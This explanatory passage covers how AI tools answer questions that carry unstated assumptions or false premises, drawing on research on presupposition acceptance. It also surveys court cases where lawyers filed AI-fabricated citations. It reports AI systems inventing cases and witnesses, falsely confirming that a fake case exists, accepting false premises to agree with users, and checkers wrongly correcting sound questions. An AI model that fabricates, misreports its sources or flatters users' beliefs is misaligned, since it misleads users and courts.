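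The singleton estimate applies to arbitrary facts, and much of law and mathematics is not arbitrary. When a tool cites a real case for the wrong holding, or applies a general rule where an exception governs, the right answer may be in its training data or even in the document it was given. Kalai and colleagues can classify such errors as results of a poor model or an unusual question, but the size of the problem then depends on quantities nobody has measured. Their framework also counts all errors equally, whether the mistake is in a middle initial or a deadline.

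"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges another gap, which it calls latent context. Suppose a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Everything in the answer may be true of mobile phones. The paper defines an error by the question and the response alone, so its definition doesn't count an answer that is wrong only because of something the user left out.

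## Unstated assumptions in questions and answers

An unstated assumption is a condition that an answer depends on but does not mention. For example, a tool may assume that a user who asked about phones meant mobile phones. If A is the condition and C is the answer, the tool has grounds for "if A, then C" but writes only C. The omission is harmless when A holds, but otherwise C may be false, incomplete or useless for that user.

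### Where the assumption comes from

Some assumptions come from the user. In one test prompt that Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote, a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. Ginsburg actually joined the majority. The question contains a false presupposition, or a false belief built into its wording. A tool that explains her reasons for dissenting has accepted that belief.

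Other assumptions fill in facts the user has not given. A question is underspecified if its right answer depends on a missing fact, such as where the user lives. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, where the wording itself has several possible meanings. An underspecified question has a clear meaning, but nothing in its text shows that a fact is missing. The user probably doesn't know that the fact matters, and the model can assume a value for it without saying so. In a long conversation, an early assumption affects every later reply and may become apparent only in the final answer, if at all.

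Some test errors that look like ignorance are caused by gaps in the question. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from a question in a standard test set. The question leaves open which championship, which year and what counts as rich, and the paper treats all three gaps as underspecification. Leading models did significantly worse on underspecified questions than on complete ones. When the researchers rewrote the questions to fill the gaps, without changing the correct answers, accuracy improved.

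Questions with a false premise and underspecified questions call for different replies. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" in its marking rules. The right response is to point out that leopards have no wings, and no further detail from the user would help. For an underspecified question, the rules accept either a request for clarification or an answer that covers several possibilities.

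### How it differs from hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that is false or that its cited source doesn't support. An answer with an unstated assumption may have neither fault. Suppose a tool writes that a landlord must return a deposit within 21 days and cites Civil Code section 1950.5, without saying that this is California law. The section exists and the deadline is correct for California, so a checker who opens the source will approve the answer. To notice that the law doesn't apply to a tenant in another state, the checker would need to know where the tenant lives.

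The categories overlap. If the tenant lives in New York, "your landlord has 21 days" is false for that tenant, and a strict evaluator could call it a hallucination. A model that invents reasons for Ginsburg's dissent has both accepted a false presupposition and hallucinated.

A tool can also accept a false presupposition without writing anything false. For example, a tenant might ask how to appeal an eviction notice that the landlord has taped to the door. In most of the United States, such a notice comes before any court case, so there is no judgment to appeal yet. A reply explaining that appeals go to a higher court and have short deadlines would be true, but the tenant would still prepare the wrong document. Calling this error an unstated assumption rather than a hallucination is useful mainly because the remedy is different. Better sources can correct a false statement about the law,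 but they don't contain facts about the user, such as which state the tenant lives in.

### A deposit in an unnamed state

Suppose a tenant who has moved out asks when the landlord must return the deposit but doesn't name a state. In New York the landlord has 14 days, under the statute in the New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*. The California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* gives 21 days. Texas allows 30 days, according to the statute in Justia's *Obligation to Refund* (2024).

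Suppose half the people who ask this question live in California, 30% in Texas and 20% in New York. These percentages are made up and leave out the other 47 states.

| Single answer | Right for | Wrong for |
|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | New York (20%) | 80% |
| "21 days" | California (50%) | 50% |
| "30 days" | Texas (30%) | 70% |

Any single answer will be wrong at least half the time. In general, the lowest possible error rate is 1 − max(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of users in state i. A tool that varied its answer in proportion to these shares would be right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and so wrong 62% of the time. More training on the law would not help, because the example already assumes the tool knows all three deadlines.

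The errors also have different consequences. A New York landlord who misses the 14-day deadline forfeits the right to keep any of the deposit, so a tenant who believes the deadline is 21 days may wait another week without realising they are already owed the full amount. A Texas tenant who believes the same may accuse the landlord nine days too early. A reply that listed all three deadlines by state would be right for everyone in the example.

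The correct answer can depend on more than the state. Texas RioGrande Legal Aid, which advises tenants, counts the 30 days from when the tenant has both moved out and given the landlord a written forwarding address. If a quarter of the Texas tenants had not given one, "30 days from moving out" would be wrong for them, or 7.5% of everyone asking. New York's statute exempts some housing, including rent-controlled flats and licensed assisted living. Models are also more accurate about the law of some places than others, as *Place Matters* (2025) found.

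### Dividing by x

A student asks an AI tutor to solve x² = 4x. The tutor divides both sides by x and gets x = 4. Dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, but zero is also a solution, since 0² = 4 × 0. Moving everything to one side to get x² − 4x = 0, then factorising it as x(x − 4) = 0, gives both solutions, x = 0 and x = 4.

A student might check the tutor's answer by putting 4 back into the equation. Both sides equal 16, so the check passes. Like the check of the landlord's citation, it tests what the answer contains and can't reveal what is missing. Each step of the working is valid for any x other than zero. An answer that ends with "x = 4" contains no false statement unless the tutor adds that 4 is the only solution.

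The student left nothing out of this question; the tool introduced the condition that x isn't zero by choosing to divide by x. The same step would be fine in a problem about a square whose area in square metres equals its perimeter in metres. Its side x also satisfies x² = 4x, but a side can't have zero length, so dividing by x is valid and 4 is the complete answer. A tutor should give that reason, because a student who sees only the cancelling may repeat it where it doesn't work. A leading model in 2026 would probably solve this equation correctly, but the same mistake is harder to spot when the divisor is a long expression. Tutors also make assumptions about learners, such as which methods they already know.

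### Why tools go along with the question

People routinely accept each other's presuppositions. If a colleague says that she has to collect her sister from the station, nobody asks for proof that she has a sister. Linguists call this accommodation. The listener adds the presupposition, without comment, to the common ground, which is the set of things both people take for granted. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. If she answers "65", he will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Contradicting him would correct his belief but might embarrass him, and people often avoid that.

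Models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same habit. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, direct questions about the positions of German political parties. It was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but 63.6% of the time when the correct answer was no. They compare this to the human wish to avoid disagreement, though a bias towards answering "yes" would produce the same figures. Preference training, which tends to reward agreement, probably adds to the habit.

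Training also discourages models from asking questions. A benchmark that compares one reply with one correct answer gives no marks for "Which state do you live in?" or "I don't know". *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) suggests that the problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, because developers optimise them to reach a single correct answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggests that the models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

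A supplier's instructions can have a similar effect. In their audit *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. They tested each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions, and labelled all 2,520 answers by hand according to whose rules each one used. With no added instructions, the four American models used US rules in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts. Most of their other answers compared countries or stayed general. When the instructions required a single answer, the four models used US rules in 69.6% of their answers to English prompts, and the rate across all seven models was 74.5%. Under the same instructions, 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used China's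 rules.

The instruction didn't say where the user was, so the extra commitment came entirely from the pressure to give one answer. A supplier who wants crisp replies may therefore be creating unstated assumptions. Someone who writes in Chinese but rents a flat in Texas is especially exposed to them. Wang and Suresh think the defaults may reflect training text, since English writing about income tax, for instance, is often about American tax, but their audit can't show the cause. The labels don't distinguish answers that named the United States from those that applied its rules without naming it, so 74.5% is an upper limit on unstated assumptions of US law. The prompts were noun phrases, and people with real problems usually write more.

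### Experiments with false presuppositions

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early legal test now mainly of historical interest, gave the models of the time questions with deliberately false premises, such as a question about a judge's dissent that never happened. The models often accepted these premises, especially the premise that a later court had overruled a case. Llama 2 accepted fewer, but often because its answers denied that the case or judge existed, which was also a hallucination.

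Lachenmaier and colleagues wanted to know whether models accept falsehoods out of ignorance. They took 38 policy claims from a German voting-advice website, where parties had recorded their own positions, and turned them into 882 loaded questions about four parties. One question was whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wants to replace the euro with a national currency, though it does not. They put each question to three models three times, and annotators classified the answers. GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition in 41.4% of answers and rejected it in 38.1%, and the rest were too vague to classify. Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted it in 64.1% and rejected it in 10.4%. Llama-3-8B accepted it in 31.3% and rejected it in 20.7%, and nearly half its answers were vague.

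They also asked about the same facts directly. When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the falsehood all three times in only 53% of cases. Correct direct answers made rejection more likely, but far from certain. The models tested are now old, and the study covers one country's politics in one language.

Sathyanathan and colleagues ran a much larger test on models available in December 2025. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and asked about each one in five ways, from mildest to strongest: a neutral question, a tentative statement of belief, a prompt that took the claim for granted, a request for an article supporting the claim, and a demand for an article with citations. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, and its labels matched those of human annotators well.

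| Model | False claims challenged, little or no reasoning | False claims challenged, with reasoning | True claims supported, little or no reasoning | True claims supported, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
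| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning helped every model challenge false claims and raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points. The reasoning models still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article with citations. They also took sides more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 5.0% on partly true claims, for which a neutral answer was correct. The two Qwen models became less accurate on true claims, which suggests that some of their improvement came from disagreeing more readily.

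The researchers then read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57%, the working showed uncertainty, and usually a small factual error then led to a confident conclusion. In 43%, the model selected or misrepresented evidence to suit the claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost all of it in response to the two kinds of writing request. This matters for legal work because a request for a brief that supports a client's position and cites authorities closely resembles the strongest level in the experiment. However, a model wrote most of the queries, so real users may word theirs differently.

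### Experiments with missing facts

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions in both complete and underspecified versions. Correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8% when details were missing, while wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%. The remaining third or so of responses to the underspecified questions must have been refusals and requests for clarification, so the models held back quite often, but this barely reduced the number of wrong answers. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, removing details changed 97 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

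Research agents search and read many documents before they write a report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted their responses to underspecified requests into three types: the agent didn't notice the missing information, noticed it and stated an assumption, or asked the user. For every agent, the most common response was not noticing. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking.

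Stating the assumption did not reliably protect the quality of the answer. In three of the four conditions, quality fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it did not notice the gap. Perhaps agents notice mainly large gaps, so those requests were harder to begin with. A measure of answer quality may also miss the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can see it and ask again.

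Legal benchmarks measure little of this, because every one that Lou and Shin know of uses questions that legal experts have already organized. Self-represented litigants write their own questions and bring mistaken beliefs about the law. In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, judges and clerks in US federal courts also listed missing material facts among the recurring problems in these litigants' filings. A high benchmark score may therefore be a fair guide to how well a tool works for a lawyer but greatly overstate how well it works for someone without a lawyer.

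### The cost of challenging sound questions

Having the tool check every question for false presuppositions before answering can make matters worse, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) show in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They tested a range of methods on four sets of questions, using Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models. Some methods prompt the model to say whether the question contains a false assumption. Others have it list the presuppositions, check each one and then write the answer. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions also tended to correct the most users who had made no mistake.

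Fact-checking was the weak point because the models tended to reject whatever they could not prove. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of true ones. Turning on reasoning lowered its acceptance of true ones to 21%. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions and accepted 76.3% of true ones.

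Even the better of these results would make an assistant irritating to use. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in about 13. If each question has one presupposition and the assistant challenges whatever its checker rejects, then at the rates for the simpler questions it would rightly challenge 12 of those 13 and wrongly challenge about 21 of the other 87. Nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be mistaken. At the rates for the cancer questions, it would wrongly challenge about 60 of the 87.

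To compare methods, they scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the averages by how common each kind of question is:

V = P · V_F + (1 − P) · V_T

When 13% of questions had a false presupposition, simply answering the question was the best method. At that share, a method that lowers the average score on sound questions by one point has to raise the average on unsound ones by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 points, to break even, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

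This is strong evidence against adding a crude checker to a general chatbot, but it applies less clearly to law. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen acknowledge that false presuppositions may be more common where lay users know little about the subject, as in law and medicine. If P were 0.4, a method would need to gain only 1.5 points for each point it lost. The formula also gives equal weight to an unnecessary correction and an accepted falsehood, but a litigant would probably tolerate several unnecessary corrections to avoid one missed deadline. The researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may check facts better.

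### Stating, asking or leaving it alone

Every answer depends on countless conditions, and a tool that listed them all would be unreadable. An answer about arithmetic assumes base ten, and nobody needs to be told. A reasonable rule is to ask a clarifying question, one that requests the missing fact, when

q · L > c

where q is the chance that the tool's default is wrong for this user, L is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the cost of asking. In the deposit example q is 0.5, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong deadline is more than twice as costly as one extra exchange, which it surely is. The rule assumes that the user can supply the fact and that the tool then gets the answer right.

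Sometimes the question already shows whether the condition applies. Taranukhin and Shwartz also wrote a version of their appeal question with a private company as the opponent. A plain "yes" with the ordinary 30-day rule passed on all their measures, although it didn't mention the exception for government agencies. The user had named the opponent, so q was close to zero.

Where a deadline does depend on a missing fact, they would give no credit for the tool's choice of response if it states the deadline as settled law. They would give only limited credit if it overclaims but also asks a useful question. The tool can instead explain the usual steps for filing a claim and hold back only the deadline until it knows the place and the event that started the time limit. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao et al., 2025) describes a system built on this principle. It works out which key facts are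 missing, asks about them with a set of options, and gives its analysis only when it has those facts. The options help because many users don't know which details matter in law.

Wang and Suresh point out that frequent requests for clarification burden newcomers and others who don't know the official terms. If a tool answers before it knows the country, they want it to state the assumed scope at the start of the reply. This works well when the user can recognise a mismatch at once, as with "in California", but less well for a condition such as "if the deadline is not jurisdictional", which most people couldn't apply to their own case.

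In tutoring, the condition an answer depends on is often part of the lesson. The tutor can state it in one line: "We can divide by x because it is a length, so it isn't zero." If x might be zero, the tutor could ask the student what happens then. The tutor already knows the answer, so the question is meant to teach and the rule about costs doesn't apply.

False presuppositions are harder, because the tool may not know whether the belief is false. It should correct the user when it has good evidence, as with Ginsburg's vote, but failing to find support for a belief does not refute it. One compromise is to state the presupposition as a condition in the answer, as in "If a court has already ruled against you, you can appeal by…" On the scales that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen used, a brief caveat like this would probably earn about 3 points when the presupposition is false and 4 when it is true,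 compared with 1 and 5 for a plain answer that accepts it. The caveat would then score higher on average only if more than a third of questions rest on a false presupposition. At their estimate of 13%, it would still be worth including if accepting a falsehood did more than about 3.3 times as much harm, per point on the scale, as an unnecessary caveat. That is unlikely for a question about the weather, but it seems easily true for one about an eviction.

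## Fabricated citations and other AI errors in court cases

### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known court case about AI errors, the errors came from requests based on a doubtful assumption. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and they needed earlier cases to support this.

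In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel described how the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to search for cases. Schwartz had always worked in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT agreed and gave some general background, but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the limit, and for more cases. His requests implied that such cases existed, and ChatGPT made some up.

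Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked the style but had not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of those cases, but neither man withdrew the brief. Schwartz had looked for one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it, but testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

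In April the court ordered LoDuca to supply copies of the cases. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, with docket numbers and the names of real judges. *Varghese* starts as a claim about one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. It also cites several other nonexistent cases. A second invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as precedent. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

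In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Because the court had raised the issue of penalties itself, it could punish the lawyers only if they had acted in bad faith. Castel found bad faith partly in their "conscious avoidance", which means suspecting that something is very probably true and choosing not to find out. LoDuca had sworn to the truth of the April filing without asking any questions about it, and had falsely claimed to be on vacation to get more time. Schwartz had kept quiet about failing to find *Varghese*. He had also told the court that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research, although it was almost his only source.

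The firm disputed the finding. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, it said its lawyers had made "a good-faith mistake" because they could not believe technology would invent cases. That is believable for the brief of 1 March, when few lawyers knew about the problem, but much harder to believe for the April filing, after the opposing side and the court had failed to find the cases. Castel said matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the error when Avianca or the court first questioned the citations. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was brought too late.

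### Corrections that keep the error

The legal writer Bryan Garner calls *Mata* the easy case in retrospect, because wholesale fabrication is easy to catch. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, he adds that the problem has since spread well beyond one courtroom. In several later cases, lawyers knew about an error and corrected only the part that others had noticed.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that went with them. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court decided in December 2025 that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. The penalties and costs from two orders came to $110,204.38, the largest sum involving a US lawyer that Vaquill found in Damien Charlotin's database. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) gives $109,700 for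 what appears to be the same case and says it may be a record.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a similar incident in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated what real cases had decided. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This arguably made the errors harder to find, since a false paraphrase takes longer to check than a false quotation.

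Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the AI search tool he had used. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but he filed the brief without checking them himself. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so the judge held Rollo alone responsible and ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not send him on an AI ethics course because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own training. The plaintiffs still won their dispute over fees.

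In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors, and Vaquill quotes the court as saying that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the motion had disclosed the use of AI and apologised.

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) gives a fuller account of how courts investigate such errors. The case reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, because a lower court had penalised a lawyer for failing to investigate a client's claims. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the quotations were supposedly from real court decisions, and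 one was a concession that the opposing party had never made. The brief also cited a decision as reversing a sanction when it had upheld one.

Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges asked which ones, and found none of the quotations in the case summaries on the free websites she named. Two other products she named use generative AI. She did not admit to using AI until the court asked her directly, and then said it had only helped her organise arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief. They thought she had probably used it for her explanation as well. They fined her $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

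Judges have repeatedly said that honesty reduces the penalty, but nobody has measured by how much. The number of false citations and the lawyer's record also matter, and Hersh had been in trouble with another federal court in 2025. Honesty does not guarantee leniency. In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, sanctioned a lawyer even though she admitted that ChatGPT had produced seven fabricated citations and said she had not meant to mislead anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains that the court applied an objective standard, which does not require the bad faith that Castel had to find in *Mata*.

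### When nobody admits using AI

In England, Frederick Ayinde asked the High Court to make the London Borough of Haringey house him while it reviewed his homelessness case. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them had the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law requires a council to provide housing during a review, although the statute says only that it "may". When the council's lawyers asked about the cases, Ayinde's law centre sent a reply drafted by Forey that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

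Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later accepted that she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) did not find her explanations coherent. In Sharp's view, Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then falsely denied it, and either would be contempt of court. The court still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because they were a poor way to settle the disputed facts. Another judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

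Forey also argued that her legal points were sound and that genuine cases supported them. She compared the fake citations to the wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. Sharp replied that this missed the point and showed "a worrying lack of insight". The comparison is also inaccurate, because the brief had misstated the statute. But it does raise a real difficulty, because an invented citation can accompany a correct conclusion, and Ayinde had received housing before the costs hearing.

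Sharp's judgment also dealt with a claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against a Qatari bank. Al-Haroun had done the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Mountford Chambers quotes the court as finding it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

### Legal products and invented witnesses

AI tools made for lawyers still carry a risk of errors. In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that errors remain a risk "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The same court had recently sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys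 for Fake Citations* reports that they had cited more than 24 fake authorities and misrepresented the lower court's order.

Court records rarely show which tool caused an error. Vaquill looked at 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026 and found that only 117 named a tool. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These figures can't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each kind without getting into trouble.

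In a New Mexico murder appeal, lawyer Stephen Aarons's brief described testimony from witnesses who did not exist, and apparently included made-up statements about the gunman's clothes. Aarons represented Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence. He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". In September 2026 the state's supreme court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons called it an honest mistake. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

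In *Mata*, ChatGPT had no legal database to search, but here it invented people even though it had the relevant documents. The error was also harder for an outsider to detect, because anyone can look up a published case, but checking whether a witness testified requires the trial record and the time to read it.

### Errors by government lawyers and judges

Government lawyers make these mistakes too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenging a change to military health coverage told the court that a federal attorney, Rudy Renfer, had filed fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases. The court checked and agreed. Brinsa describes a Justice Department misconduct finding that seems to concern the same case. When a court demanded an explanation, a government attorney said he had accidentally filed a draft, without mentioning AI. The department's investigators found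 that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court.

Some judges have published errors too. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised two judges for faulty rulings. TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI* mentions two federal judges, presumably the same ones, who withdrew AI-assisted opinions after lawyers pointed out hallucinated citations.

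A false statement in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check a brief, but a ruling decides the parties' rights, and other lawyers may cite it as a precedent. Checking that the ruling exists will not reveal the false statement in it. In 2023 Castel had worried about a different harm, that people might defy genuine rulings by pretending to doubt that they were real.

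### What Charlotin's database counts

Most estimates of how often AI errors appear in court cases rely on a database kept by Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He began collecting cases in April 2025, after noticing how little evidence there was about hallucinations in law. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

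Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. He does not try to count fake citations that no court has written about.

The total includes cases in which the court only issued a warning, so it is not a count of sanctions, although people often read it as one. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a payment of more than one dollar in 158. The median payment was $3,000, so six-figure penalties like the one in *Couvrette* are very unusual. Coverage also varies by country, and Charlotin finds US cases more easily because US court records are more accessible.

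Two people keep national lists. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee reaches 100 entries, up from the two or three he knew of in February 2025. His criteria are looser than Charlotin's, because he includes suspected and disputed cases. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) found 111 Canadian decisions that together mentioned at least 211 nonexistent cases. Of these decisions, 7 were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Macintosh Zheng, who is building a tool to check citations, regards the count of fake cases as a minimum, because the court did not identify the fake cases in 54 of the decisions.

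### Who files these documents

In all three countries, most of the known cases involve people without a lawyer.

| Collection | Entries | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's US entries, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| Lee's UK list, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Macintosh Zheng's Canadian list, March 2026 | 111 | 78% | Not given |

Lee puts the remaining 18% of the UK entries in mixed or unclear categories. He counts lawyers acting for themselves as self-represented, so the UK and US percentages are not strictly comparable.

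People without lawyers account for far more of these cases than their share of lawsuits would suggest. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal court records, found that they filed 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-standing share of around 11%. The comparison is rough, because Charlotin also includes state courts and defendants. Still, one would expect a large gap because, as Macintosh Zheng points out, someone without legal training has no reason to suspect that a neatly formatted list of cases might be fictional.

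The lawyers in these cases mostly come from small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) traced the lawyers in 114 US cases up to October 2025 to 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than 1,000. Small practices make up much of the profession, and nobody knows how much small and large firms each use AI, so these figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Small firms may also have fewer staff to check a brief, and some lack good research databases, as Schwartz's did.

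Repeat offenders are rare. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, and courts criticised one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days.

### Why the 2026 counts fell

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth-quarter count was 117 by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. That is reasonable, because current models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023 and more of them search for sources. But several other things could also lower the counts.

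The most obvious is late discovery. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a total of only 712 on 29 December 2025, so about 230 of those 944, or a quarter, must have been added to the database later. The third-quarter count would need to rise by only 23% to match the first quarter's.

A snapshot from 17 May 2026, when the database contained 1,455 cases, gives a better idea of the delay. Based on the November figures, courts had issued about 1,630 decisions by then, assuming the second quarter's were evenly spread, so the database was about 175 short. If courts had kept up the first quarter's pace until 23 November, there would be about 290 more cases than the database contained on that date. A shortfall the size of May's would account for about 60% of these. Late discovery could therefore explain much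 of the fall, but probably not all of it.

The pace at which Charlotin added cases also slowed in the autumn.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | – |
| 3 April 2026 | Just over 1,200 | About 5 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | About 6 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

This is some evidence of a real decline, because a constant delay would not by itself reduce the number of cases arriving each day. But the last period is short, and Charlotin may have spent less time searching. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

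Court decisions also lag behind the filings they discuss. In *Fletcher*, the court demanded an explanation three months after the brief and imposed the penalty two months later. Many decisions from late 2026 therefore concern documents from the first half of the year or earlier, and provide little evidence about the newest models.

A shift to subtler errors could reduce the counts without making court filings more accurate. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) stresses how hard these are to discover, and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that a simple database lookup will not reveal them.

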